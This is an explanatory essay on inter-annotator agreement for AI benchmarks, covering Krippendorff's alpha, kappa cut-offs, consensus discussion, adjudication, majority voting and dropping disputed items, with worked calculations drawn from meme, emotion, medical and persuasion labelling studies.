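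One overall coefficient can hide large differences within a dataset. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 17 people used a five-point scale to rate the harmfulness of four AI models' answers to text-only and multimodal prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Alpha was 0.799 overall, and almost the same for multimodal prompts (0.792) as for text-only ones (0.804). By model, however, it ranged from 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.818 for GPT-4o.

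Alpha can be low because people disagree more, or because the ratings vary little and less disagreement is expected by chance. Claude's answers were the least often harmful, so a narrow spread of ratings is a plausible explanation. A rough test is to reduce the scale to "harmful" and "not harmful". The expected disagreement, Dₑ, then follows from the share of answers rated harmful, and the observed disagreement is (1 − α) × Dₑ.

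| Model | Alpha | Share of answers rated harmful | Expected disagreement | Implied observed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 19% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 0.794 | 39% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.689 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.534 | 11% | 0.20 | 0.09 |

By this estimate, people disagreed about Claude's answers no more than about Qwen's. If Claude's ratings had been as spread out as Qwen's, with the same observed disagreement, Claude's alpha would have been about 0.81. The narrow spread of Claude's ratings can therefore account for the whole gap in alpha between the two models.

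The spread of ratings explains only part of the gap between Claude and GPT-4o. With Claude's narrower spread, GPT-4o's alpha would fall from 0.82 to about 0.71, which is a little over a third of the gap to Claude's 0.53. The rest of the gap implies that annotators disagreed more about Claude's answers than about GPT-4o's. Spread cannot explain Pixtral's middling alpha, because Pixtral's ratings were about as varied as Qwen's. The estimate is crude because it splits ratings into two groups, while the real alphas come from five-point ratings. The split ignores whether annotators were one point apart or four.

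Another explanation, from Van Doren and Ford, is that Claude refused more often. Annotators could mark an answer as a plain refusal or rate it "not at all harmful", and more than half of the disagreements about Claude were between those two options. These disagreements affect alpha only if the calculation treated refusals as a separate level, which it may not have, since the scale is described as having five points. Either way, annotators who chose those two options agreed that the answer did no harm. For Pixtral, more than 20% of the disagreements were at the top of the scale, over how severe the harm was, which is a more serious problem for a safety test.

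The overall alpha of 0.80 is also higher than three of the four models' own alphas, which average 0.71. Pooling the models adds the large differences between them to the expected disagreement, so the overall alpha partly reflects how easy it is to tell Pixtral's answers from Claude's. To judge how reliable the labels are for one model, a reader needs that model's own alpha.

### Counting how far apart two ratings are

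Emotion datasets often have low coefficients. To see what lay behind them, Du and Hoste (2025), in *Another Approach to Agreement Measurement and Prediction with Emotion Annotations*, had four students label 94 of the UniC clips in the usual four forms. The students chose an emotion and rated sentiment and arousal from 1 to 5. Du and Hoste propose reporting the *absolute annotation difference* alongside kappa and alpha. For ratings, it is the gap between two people's scores for the same clip:

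Dᵢ = |xᵢ − yᵢ|

They calculated it for all six pairs of students and counted how often each gap occurred.

| Form of the clip | Kappa, emotion | Alpha, sentiment (ordinal) | Sentiment ratings at most one point apart | Alpha, arousal (ordinal) | Arousal ratings at most one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.32 | 0.64 | 93% | 0.01 | 72% |
| Sound | 0.27 | 0.48 | 90% | 0.21 | 83% |
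| Silent video | 0.19 | 0.46 | 89% | 0.32 | 86% |
| Whole clip | 0.29 | 0.52 | 88% | 0.23 | 79% |

Du and Hoste conclude that about 90% of the sentiment ratings show strong agreement and that most disagreement is over intensity, such as "weakly positive" against "very positive". For emotions, they plotted each category by its average sentiment and arousal and measured the distance between the two labels. Students confused contentment with joy more than any other pair, on over 10% of the instances in every form. Such confusions point to categories that a team might merge or define better.

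Like percentage agreement, though, the new measure can be high by chance. Two people who pick scores from 1 to 5 at random are at most one point apart 52% of the time, or 78% of the time if they use only the three middle scores. For the arousal ratings of transcripts, alpha was 0.01, so the students agreed barely better than chance, yet 72% of their ratings were within one point of each other.

Alpha for sentiment was higher for whole clips (0.52) than for sound (0.48), although slightly fewer of the whole-clip ratings were close together. Du and Hoste suggest that large disagreements were rarer or milder for whole clips, but their percentages give an average squared gap of 0.95 for whole clips and 0.91 for sound. The higher alpha must therefore come from greater expected disagreement, meaning that the whole-clip ratings were more spread out across the scale. A narrower spread of ratings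 lowered Claude's figure.

Du and Hoste also used the gaps to train a model that predicts from a text how much annotators will disagree about it. Its accuracy was 51.64%, against 41.71% for a model trained on an earlier measure, the share of votes that went against the majority. These figures are not strictly comparable, since each model predicted its own measure of disagreement. Their argument for the new measure is still sound, because three votes for "positive" and two for "neutral" give the same minority share as three for "positive", one for "neutral" and one for "negative", but people disagree more in the second case. The new measure is 0.77 for the first case and 1.26 for the second. It is the square root of the average squared gap between the annotators, which is also how the interval version of alpha measures disagreement on a single item.

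### Where the cut-offs come from

Papers often describe a kappa as "moderate" or "substantial", terms that come from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. On their scale, a negative kappa is "poor" agreement, 0 to 0.2 is "slight", up to 0.4 is "fair", up to 0.6 is "moderate", up to 0.8 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". They introduced these bands to discuss one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients' records into four classes from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 48% of 69 patients from New Orleans, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and gave no evidence for where they drew the lines.

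The stricter cut-offs come from Krippendorff. Du and Hoste summarise his advice as relying on data with an alpha above 0.8, drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and discarding anything lower. They also credit the 0.667 threshold to Landis and Koch, whose scale has no boundary there. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) trace the 0.8 rule to a remark about content analysis practice in Krippendorff's 1980 book. He noted that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant if reliability was below 0.8. Carletta had helped to spread the rule in a 1996 paper that applied it to kappa. A rule based on correlating variables thus came to be used with a different coefficient and for training and testing models.

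Reidsma and Carletta tested by simulation whether 0.8 is a safe threshold for that second use. They created 3,000 artificial items, each with a known correct label and a feature related to it, and simulated annotators who made mistakes. They trained a neural network on the annotators' labels for 2,000 items and scored it on the other 1,000, against both the annotators' labels and the correct ones. When the annotators' mistakes were random, the network scored better against the correct labels, because it had learned the real pattern and the mistakes lowered its score against the annotators' labels. When the annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappas it scored better against their labels than against the correct ones. These inflated scores could occur even with a kappa above 0.8 if the feature was only weakly related to the correct label, but occurred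 only below about 0.55 if the relation was very strong.

The simulation applies most directly to models that learn from the same annotators who later grade them. It has only one feature and a simple kind of bias, so the thresholds would differ in other settings. But it shows that the same kappa can be harmless or misleading depending on whether the disagreements follow a pattern. Reidsma and Carletta suggest checking for a pattern by taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether one annotator's labels predict the other's. If they do, the disagreement is not random. If they don't, that is weaker evidence that the disagreement is random, because some patterns would not show up in this test.

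The cut-offs also ignore how many people stand behind each label. Alpha and the kappas estimate how well one annotator matches another, whereas a benchmark usually combines several annotators' answers. James cites a framework by Wong and Paritosh that measures the reliability of combined labels instead. For averaged ratings, a standard formula gives an approximate answer:

reliability of the average of *k* annotators = *k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

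Here *r* is the reliability of a single annotator. The DIVE image ratings had an agreement of 0.24, too low to keep under Krippendorff's rule. But averages of about 32 ratings per image would have a reliability of about 0.91, compared with 0.49 for averages of three. Another 32 people from the same pool would therefore give similar averages, but individual raters still disagree about the images, and a different pool might give different results.

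How large kappa should be depends on how the assessment will be used, according to the University of York's teaching page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*. A benchmark needs more reliable labels to distinguish two models that score three points apart than to distinguish a working model from a broken one.

### Agreement and correct labels

High agreement shows that annotators apply a scheme in the same way. Artstein and Poesio distinguish this *reliability* from *validity*, which is whether the labels capture what they should, and note that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Suppose annotators are told to label an image as harmful if it contains a weapon and harmless otherwise. Two annotators would rarely disagree, and kappa might reach 0.95, but they would label a photograph of a sword in a museum as harmful and an image of a suicide note as harmless. A vaguer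 guideline about real damage to people would probably lower their agreement and bring the labels closer to what the benchmark is meant to measure.

Showing that labels are valid requires evidence from outside the agreement study. James suggests comparing labels with external references and publishing examples of ambiguous items. For a harm benchmark, a team could check whether the images its annotators call harmful are also the ones that users report or people in the targeted groups object to.

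A high coefficient is also weak evidence that the categories are good. As the earlier example with a single label showed, annotators can agree perfectly on labels that distinguish nothing. The coefficient S also rises when unused categories are added to the list. If two annotators agree on 80% of the balanced images using "harmful" and "harmless", S is 0.60. If the team adds eight categories that nobody uses, S treats all ten as equally likely, Pₑ falls to 0.10, and the same labels score (0.80 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 = 0.78. Cohen's kappa and alpha avoid this problem because they estimate chance agreement from the categories people used.

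A team can also raise its coefficient without improving the categories. Annotators who compare notes first will agree more, and dropping disputed items removes the evidence of disagreement. A published figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the team reports when they calculated it and from which items. Artstein (2017) recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, not just to accept or reject an annotation scheme. For a meme benchmark, this could mean finding out whether the disagreements come from one pair of categories, one annotator or one kind of meme, since each needs a different fix.

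## Settling disagreement by discussion

A paper may report only that "disagreements were resolved by discussion". That phrase can refer to at least four procedures, and the labels depend on different things in each.

| Procedure | What happens to the rent meme | What the label then depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Full group review | Ana, Ben, Carla and other team members discuss the meme until they agree or drop it | Who takes part and who persuades whom |
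| Two annotators confer | Ana and Ben explain their answers to each other, and either may switch | Which two people meet |
| A senior person decides | Dana reads the three answers and picks one | Dana's judgement, and how far the earlier answers sway it |
| The team rewrites the guidelines | The team adds a rule about mocking office-holders, and annotators label the meme again | The new rule |

A new rule affects every meme about an office-holder, not only the disputed one. Klie and colleagues warn that changing the process can make later batches of labels differ from earlier ones, and that a team may have to relabel old material if the guidelines change too much.

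Annotators' original labels are a poor basis for predicting how their discussion will end. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a project that kept two experts' independent labels and the decisions they later reached together. The researchers gave each expert's original label to a copy of the language model GPT-4o and let the two copies debate for up to ten rounds. The copies reached the experts' decision in 52.1% of cases, and in 47.6% when they were also told to play the experts' personas. A language model is an imperfect stand-in for an expert, but a reader with only the original labels is unlikely to predict the experts' decisions much better.

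### Six people and 950 memes

Dimitrov and colleagues labelled 950 memes for 22 persuasion techniques, and six people discussed every meme. After a pilot round, three of them separately marked the techniques in each meme's text, then met the other three to settle the text labels. Next, the same three annotators saw the whole meme with the settled text labels and looked for techniques that depend on the picture. All six then met again to settle the labels for those techniques.

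The paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha for each annotator: 0.83, 0.91 and 0.56, with a mean of 0.77. It calls these figures inter-annotator agreement, but each one compares an annotator's labels with the final labels, which that annotator helped to decide. This tends to give a higher figure than comparing independent annotators. If three people tossed coins to decide whether each meme contains a smear, any two of them would match half of the time, which is a kappa of 0. But each would match the majority of the three 75% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.5, because their own vote counts towards the majority. Some of the annotators' original labels also remain after a discussion, although a discussion is not a vote.

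The procedure probably raised the figures in two other ways. According to Dimitrov and colleagues, the meeting about the text labels also served as training, so the annotators had heard one another's reasoning before they labelled the pictures. They also all started labelling the pictures from the same settled text labels.

Dimitrov and colleagues defend their labels by reporting that most differences arose because one annotator had missed a technique. Annotators less often disagreed about which technique a passage used or where the passage began and ended. If that is right, the discussion improved the labels considerably. Suppose each of three annotators independently spots 70% of the techniques and never adds a wrong one, and the group keeps everything that anyone found. The settled labels then include 97% of the techniques (1 − 0.3³). However, measuring agreement against the settled labels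 still overstates how well the annotators agree with each other. Each annotator has found 72% of the settled labels (0.70 ÷ 0.97), while any two annotators share only 54% of the labels that either of them used (0.49 ÷ 0.91).

Annotators can easily miss a technique in these memes, which contain 2.61 techniques on average and as many as eight. The most common pair is loaded language and smears, which occur together in 309 memes. This is about the number expected by chance, since loaded language appears in 492 memes and smears in 602 (492 × 602 ÷ 950 ≈ 312). Loaded language and name calling occur together in 243 memes, compared with about 180 expected by chance. An insult such as "traitor" fits both definitions. An annotator who marks it only as name calling may have overlooked the loaded language, or may think that one label is enough for one word. Both cases look like a missed technique in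 the data, but the second is a difference of opinion about overlapping categories.

The expert's recheck of settled meme labels by Bassi and colleagues, described earlier, gives the defence some support, because missing techniques far outnumbered confused ones. But over a third of the corrections removed wrong labels that had remained after the annotators' discussions.

The alpha of 0.56 is harder to interpret. The third annotator may have missed many techniques, or may have read the memes differently and lost the arguments. Agreement among the three sets of original labels would be a fairer measure of reliability, and a list of the labels each annotator gave up would help show which explanation is right.

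### Disputes that stay open

The meme team failed to reach a conclusion on only five memes, which it dropped, but people may also give way because they are expected to agree. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, gave annotators an alternative to agreeing. They recruited 316 crowd workers for two text tasks. In the sarcasm task, annotators decided whether product reviews that had split earlier annotators three to two were sarcastic. In the relation task, they used a written definition to decide whether a sentence states that a person lived or died in a place.

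Each annotator first labelled ten texts alone. The system then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The members gave their reasons in two rounds of text chat under made-up names. Each then privately chose one of the two categories or a third option, "irresolvable". A dispute counted as resolved only if the whole group chose the same category. Because some people dropped out, about a third of the 308 groups in the analysis had only two members, one on each side.

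After the discussion, members also chose reasons for the dispute from a list. Groups were less likely to resolve a dispute if they blamed personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. In the statistical model, the odds of a resolution when everyone blamed personal taste were about 12% of the odds when nobody did, compared with about 23% for each of the other two reasons. Part of this link may exist because people who have just failed to agree have a reason to call the question a matter of taste.

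The kind of task mattered less. Groups resolved sarcasm disputes slightly more often than relation disputes, other things being equal, but the gap was not statistically significant. A team therefore can't assume that discussion will settle every dispute on a factual task or none on a subjective one.

Groups whose members wrote similar amounts resolved fewer disputes than groups in which one person wrote much more than another. Schaekermann and colleagues found this surprising, since people usually regard balanced participation as a good sign. Perhaps both sides had a case to make in the balanced discussions, while in the lopsided ones somebody either had a decisive argument or gave up. If a benchmark reports only that its annotators reached consensus, readers can't tell whether a decisive argument settled a dispute or somebody gave up.

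### How a majority grows

Discussion can also increase agreement in a group without making the group more accurate. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) studies questions with two possible answers. People who learn that most others agree with them rarely change their minds, while people in the minority sometimes do. The majority therefore tends to grow whether or not it is right.

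Suppose five annotators split three to two over whether a meme is harmful. After hearing the others' votes, each minority member switches with probability 0.5 and each majority member with probability 0.1. The expected size of the original majority is then

3 × (1 − 0.1) + 2 × 0.5 = 3.7

Because the calculation does not depend on which answer is correct, the expected number of correct annotators rises from 3 to 3.7 if the majority was right and falls from 2 to 1.3 if it was wrong. With these probabilities, the majority loses its lead in only about 8% of such discussions, and 18% end in unanimity. Most of the time the label stays the same and the group merely looks surer of it. Since the majority has three members and the minority has two, the minority would gain ground on average only if majority members switched more than two thirds as often as minority members.

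Becker and colleagues tested this in 60 trials, each with 20 people answering one factual question, such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think that science and technology improve our lives. Participants answered, saw how the others had answered, and then answered again. The 33 groups that started with a correct majority gained an average of 9.3 percentage points in accuracy, while the 26 that started with a wrong majority lost an average of 6.3 points. In one of those 26, a 53% majority for the wrong answer grew to 74%. Averaged over all 59 groups, accuracy rose by about 2.4 points, which hides the harm to the groups that most needed help.

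People who were wrong changed their answers more often than people who were right (21% versus 13%), but not enough to overcome the majority's influence. Becker and colleagues recommend that groups that have to vote keep their votes independent. If people must talk first, the researchers suggest that they share facts and leave out opinions.

The participants in this experiment saw only one another's votes, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a good argument might let a minority win. In the groups that Schaekermann and colleagues studied, people did exchange arguments. The majority's answer prevailed in about half of the 136 cases with two people against one, and Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that their procedure discouraged people from simply following the majority. But the other half includes cases that stayed unresolved, so the result does not mean that a lone dissenter persuaded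 the other two half of the time. The "irresolvable" option probably helped dissenters hold out, and a team that has to publish one label for every meme usually does not offer it.

### Questions with a right answer

The best evidence that discussion improves accuracy comes from tasks with a known answer. Schaekermann and colleagues had correct labels for 25 of their relation sentences, and annotators who discussed their disputes were significantly more accurate afterwards than before. Two smaller groups reconsidered their answers without talking to anyone, one of them after learning that others disagreed, and neither improved significantly. The gain therefore seems to come from exchanging arguments, and not just from reconsidering or learning of the disagreement. The later score excludes answers that annotators had changed to "irresolvable", so it may omit some of the hardest cases.

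Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) built Cicero, a system that matched two annotators who had given different answers, let them argue in a chat window, and then matched them with others who still disagreed. For 23 difficult sentences about where people had lived, average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points. In a comparison group, annotators who disagreed only read a written argument for the other answer, and accuracy rose by 6.8 points. Another 12 people played a word game in which they chose which of seven to ten words best fit a set of clues. Their accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion.

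These results seem to conflict with those of Becker and colleagues, but the conditions were different. Cicero's annotators met one opponent at a time, so they could not see which answer was more popular. They had also passed a test on the task, and the instructions for the sentences listed five short rules they could cite. Under one rule, annotators could conclude that a national official lives in the country, but not that a city official lives in the city. Someone who knows that rule can correct any number of people who have overlooked it. When Chen and colleagues read the chats, they attributed 79% of the changed answers on the sentences to a convincing argument and 18% to learning the rules. They had checked beforehand that every word puzzle had one best answer. There may be no equivalent rule for judging whether a meme is harmful.

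Discussion does not help every group, even when the question has a right answer. In *DeliChess* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026), members of 107 groups of two to five people solved chess puzzles alone, discussed them, and then answered again. Each puzzle offered five moves ranked by a chess engine, and players scored 1 for the best move, ½ for the second best, and so on. The mean score rose from 0.473 to 0.552 after discussion. Scores improved in 157 of the 321 discussions, stayed the same in 50, and fell in 114.

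Discussion is also slow. A Cicero discussion took each person an average of 225 seconds, while reading and considering a written argument took 14 seconds. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping discussion for the hardest questions, such as those in a demanding test set.

### Adding context or changing the rules

Discussion may not settle a disagreement about a meme if annotators lack the background to understand it. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, therefore choose a remedy for each item based on why its ratings are uncertain. Their annotators mark the range of ratings they would accept instead of giving a single rating. Wide ranges suggest that the item is ambiguous, while narrow ranges in different places suggest that people disagree. Ambiguous items get more context, such as the comment an online remark was replying to. A small group discusses each disputed item and writes a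 guideline for similar cases. New annotators then label the items again with the added context or guidelines.

Chen and Zhang tried both remedies on 50 word pairs that annotators rated for similarity and 50 Wikipedia comments that annotators rated for toxicity. They looked at the top 10% of items for each problem.

| Remedy and what it was meant to reduce | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
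| Context, for the most ambiguous items | Ambiguity fell by 21.4% | Ambiguity fell by 25.7% |
| Guidelines from discussion, for the most disputed items | Disagreement fell by 22.2% | Disagreement fell by 11.2% |

The top 10% of 50 items is only five. Items with extreme scores in one round also tend to have less extreme scores in the next, even if nobody does anything to them. There is a rough check on this, because new annotators also labelled the same five items with the other remedy. The mismatched remedy did not significantly reduce the problem, so matching the remedy to the problem probably did matter.

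The guidelines had no significant effect on ambiguity or disagreement when used on all the items. Chen and Zhang suggest that some guidelines were too narrow or too vague to apply elsewhere. One for the toxicity task read "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic". On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines lowered disagreement but made annotators less sure of their own ratings, perhaps by giving them more to consider. In a simulation, applying a remedy only where the scores indicated a need for one lowered average ambiguity and disagreement, but not significantly.

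A strict guideline can also lead annotators to give labels they disagree with. This is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to test whether models can apply the team's rules, but misleading if the paper presents the labels as people's opinions about harm.

### When a specialist decides

Adjudication works best against mistakes that most annotators make, since a majority vote cannot correct those. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers checked the answers section by section, with several annotators for most sections. Of 1,741 sections with a factual claim, the annotators unanimously found an error in only 6 and disagreed about 402.

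Cecil and Freedman also had GPT-5 look for errors. They then sent 834 sections, nearly all of which had drawn conflicting judgements from people or the model, to two sets of adjudicators. One set was medical experts, and the other was fact-checkers who looked for published evidence. Both found errors in most of these sections. Judged against the labels after the medical experts' review, a single annotator in the first round had caught only 21% of the errors. Annotators similarly missed techniques in the propaganda memes. If two annotators overlook an error and a third spots it, a majority vote discards the correct answer.

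But the adjudicators also disagreed with each other. Two medical experts reviewed the same 114 sections and gave the same label to 81% of them, agreeing that 90 had an error and 2 had none. Alpha was only 0.05, and when one expert found no error, the other agreed 15% of the time. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of sections, with an alpha of about 0.15. The adjudicators saw mostly suspicious sections, so we can't tell from these figures how well they would agree on ordinary ones. But another expert would have changed some of the final labels, especially the decisions that a section was fine.

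Who settles the labels can change a model's score dramatically. Cecil and Freedman scored GPT-5's search for errors against three sets of labels:

| Labels used for scoring | Share of GPT-5's reported errors that counted as errors | Share of the errors that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| Only sections on which all first-round annotators agreed | 2% | 83% |
| The same, plus medical experts' decisions | 90% | 71% |
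| The same, plus fact-checkers' decisions | 90% | 80% |

Nearly all of GPT-5's reports were false alarms when scored against the first set, but it looked like a good detector when scored against the other two. The adjudicated scores somewhat favour GPT-5 because its reports helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw. New runs of the model did worse but still found far more errors than a single annotator.

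Adjudicators may also be swayed by what they read. The medical experts first judged each section, then read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5, and then revised their judgement. Some who had found no error at first reported one after reading the comments. Cecil and Freedman, who point out that a comment may draw attention to a real problem or be convincing but wrong, recorded the judgements at each step and so could see where the comments had changed them. For the rent meme, Dana could likewise write down her own answer before reading those of Ana, Ben and Carla.

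### Testing a settled label with a second panel

Discussion is most likely to remove an error when someone can point to something the others overlooked, such as a caption, a written rule or a fact about the person in the picture. If Carla chose "harmful" because she mistook the politician for a private citizen, Ana can correct her, and Carla will probably give the corrected answer if she labels the meme again next month. Discussion is more likely to hide a real difference in judgment when everyone has seen the same evidence and knows the same rules. Carla may still think that the meme stirs up contempt, but agree to "not harmful" to end a long meeting.

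In both cases the group ends up unanimous, so its agreement after the discussion does not show which one happened. A second, independent panel can help tell them apart. Its members should be as well qualified as the first panel's and should not have seen that panel's labels or reasons. They label the disputed items alone and then discuss them. The team compares the two panels' labels before and after the discussions.

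Suppose two panels vote on 100 disputed memes, and their majority labels match on 60. Each panel then discusses the memes until it is unanimous. If the settled labels match on 90, the increase suggests that the discussions corrected mistakes. If they still match on only 60, each panel has become surer of its labels but agrees no more with the other, as one would expect if the minority in each panel had simply adopted the majority's label.

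The panels also need to differ in ways that might affect their judgments. Two panels of students from the same course could overlook the same things and agree on every meme. If a panel of tenants settles on "not harmful" for the rent meme and a panel of landlords settles on "harmful", both may have discussed it carefully, and a single label would hide their disagreement. To see such patterns, the team needs to keep the labels from before the discussion, which is one reason to publish them.

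A smaller version uses only the items whose label changed. Suppose the first panel overturned its own majority label on 20 memes after discussion. If new annotators who vote without discussion choose the new label on 15 or more of them, chance is an unlikely explanation, since coin tosses would do this only about 2% of the time. A low number is harder to interpret because, on questions like Cicero's, most people make the same mistake until someone mentions the rule, so new annotators might repeat the error that the first panel corrected. For such questions, the second panel needs to discuss the items too.

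Some of the data for such a comparison already exist. Schaekermann and colleagues had up to 16 separate groups discuss each of the ten most ambiguous texts in both of their tasks. Anyone can use their published results to check how often groups that resolved the same dispute reached the same answer.

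## What majority votes and removed items do to model scores

Discussing disagreements takes time, so many teams use the majority vote instead, or drop the items on which the votes split. Either choice changes model scores. The change is easiest to calculate for a question with a right answer, such as whether a photograph shows a weapon.

### When voting corrects mistakes

Suppose each annotator answers correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority of three is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), so it is right 89.6% of the time. A majority of five is right 94.2% of the time.

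Voting helps much less if annotators make their mistakes on the same photographs. Suppose three quarters of the photographs are easy and annotators get 95% of them right. In the other quarter the weapon is half hidden, and annotators get only 35% right. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right on only 81.5% of the photographs and a majority of five on 80.8%. Most people miss the weapon in the hard photographs, so extra votes make a wrong label more likely there.

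Published estimates of the share of wrong labels vary widely. Klie and colleagues cite about 6% for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs; 24% for TACRED, a dataset about how the people and organisations in a sentence are related; and up to 30% for GoEmotions. The GoEmotions figure assumes that an emotion label can be plainly wrong, which is often doubtful.

### Smaller gaps and reversed rankings

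Let *a* be the share of items that a model truly gets right and *g* the share of recorded labels that are right. With two categories, the model's answer matches the label if both are right or both are wrong. If the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the annotators', the measured score is

m = ag + (1 − a)(1 − g)

For a majority vote of three annotators, the probability *g* that the label is correct is 0.896. A model that is truly right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.896 + 0.05 × 0.104 = 85.6%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 81.7%.

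| Labels from | Share of labels that are right | Score of the 95% model | Score of the 90% model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 80.0% | 77.0% | 74.0% | 3.0 |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 85.6% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Majority of five | 94.2% | 89.8% | 85.4% | 4.4 |
| No mistakes | 100% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 5.0 |

Rearranging the formula gives m = (1 − g) + a(2g − 1). Wrong labels therefore multiply the gap between two models by 2g − 1, which is 0.792 for a majority of three. With many categories, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label, and the factor is close to g. In both cases the better model stays ahead on average, but the smaller gap is harder to tell from chance.

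The order can reverse if a model makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Let *w* be the share of wrongly labelled items on which the model gives the right answer. It loses credit for those answers and gains credit for its wrong answers on the other mislabelled items, so

m = a + (1 − g)(1 − 2w)

A model that always gives the majority's label (*w* = 0) scores 100%, although it is right only 89.6% of the time. A perfect model (*w* = 1) scores 89.6%.

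Much less copying is enough to reverse a ranking. The 95% model from the table scores 85.6% if its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. If the 90% model repeats the annotators' mistake on 30% of the mislabelled items, *w* is 0.70 and it scores 85.8%, which ranks it above the 95% model even though it is wrong twice as often.

Models can learn annotators' mistakes by training on labels from the same people, as in the simulation by Reidsma and Carletta. They may also share a shortcut with the annotators, such as relying on a meme's caption more than its picture. If an AI model drafted the labels and annotators only checked them, that model and closely related ones have an advantage on the benchmark.

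### Why "human ceiling" is a loose term

Researchers often compare a model with a "human ceiling", meaning how well people do on the same test. In the example with three annotators, several figures could claim that name:

| Who takes the test | Match with the majority label |
|---|---|
| A new annotator who is right 80% of the time | 73.8% |
| One of the three annotators who produced the label | 84.0% |
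| Someone who is always right | 89.6% |
| Someone who copies the majority | 100% |

The first two people are equally skilled, but the second scores higher because their own vote helped decide the label. None of the first three figures is an upper limit on a model's score. A model that beats the new annotator may be more accurate, or it may just share more of the panel's mistakes.

Nobody can calculate *g* for a question with no right answer, such as whether the rent meme is harmful. A better reference is how often a second panel, chosen the same way, gives the same label. Suppose 60% of potential annotators would call a meme harmful. A panel of three then labels it "harmful" with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%. Two such panels give the same label with probability 0.648² + 0.352² = 54.4%.

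| Share of possible annotators who say "harmful" | Chance that a panel of three says "harmful" | Chance that two panels give the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 54.4% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 66.1% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 81.4% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 94.6% |

A model can also score above the second panel's rate. If it always gives the answer most people would give, it matches the first panel at the rate in the middle column. On a benchmark with equal numbers of these four kinds of meme, it would average 82.5%, compared with 74.1% for a second panel. A model that scores well above 82.5% on a large benchmark of this kind has probably learned the habits of the particular people who labelled the memes.

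A team with six annotators per item can estimate the second panel's rate by splitting them at random into two panels of three. With only three annotators per item, it has to recruit more annotators for at least a sample of items.

### Removing most of the pictures

Many teams avoid these problems by dropping the items on which annotators disagree. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge if a picture makes a message such as "Do not smoke" more persuasive. It drew on an existing dataset in which four annotators rated each picture with its message from 0 to 10. It used only the 14,161 AI-generated pictures, partly because of licensing and partly because many of the web pictures did not fit their messages.

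The annotators used the scale very differently, with personal averages ranging from 0.02 to 10. Lee and colleagues therefore counted a score above the annotator's own upper quartile as a vote for "persuasive" and one below the lower quartile as a vote for "unpersuasive". Scores in between gave no vote. They kept a picture if at least 75% of its votes agreed. That left 7% of the pool, with 823 pictures for training and 206 for testing.

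| Stage | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Original ratings from 0 to 10 | 0.151 |
| Votes | 0.292 |
| Votes on the pictures that remained | 0.500 |

Some of the last increase comes from the selection itself. If four people voted by tossing coins and the team kept only the pictures with at least three matching votes, alpha for those pictures would be about 0.20. The 0.500 figure is clearly higher, but the baseline for judging it is 0.20 rather than 0.

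Lee and colleagues do not report how many pictures they removed for each reason, but we can roughly work out which ones they kept. On the remaining pictures, an average of 87.5% of the votes were for the majority label. Each picture had at most four votes, so the 75% rule kept only pictures with a unanimous vote or a three-to-one split, and half must have split three to one. If the two labels are equally common, an alpha of 0.500 then fits only if nearly all the unanimous pictures also had four votes. The study therefore seems to have kept only pictures on which all four annotators voted.

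Each annotator voted on at most about half of the pictures, because the middle half of their scores did not count. If the four had each voted on half independently, all four would have voted on about one picture in sixteen, or some 885 of the 14,161. By this estimate, most of the missing pictures were removed because at least one annotator gave them a middling score, and fewer because annotators contradicted each other.

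Lee and colleagues acknowledge that persuasiveness depends on the viewer. They chose pictures with enough agreement because theirs was a first study of how models reason about persuasion, and they wanted stable labels that depended less on personal taste. This is a reasonable way to study reasoning, but it limits what the scores mean. Their four fine-tuned models reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two labels) of 72.5% to 75.7%, compared with 50.6% to 65.2% before training. These scores measure how well a model separates pictures that most annotators put near the top of their own scale from pictures that most put near the bottom. They don't measure how it would do on the other 93% of pictures, and no one can tell in advance whether a new picture belongs to that 93%.

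### Removing memes without a majority

*IRON-Meme* lost a much smaller share of its items at this stage. Of 1,410 memes, 30.85% had perfect agreement, another 48.01% had a majority for at least part of the answer, and the team dropped the remaining 21%. Bollici and colleagues had already removed far more from an initial set of roughly 37,000 by keeping only memes built on an established template, such as "Distracted Boyfriend", partly to make their purpose less ambiguous.

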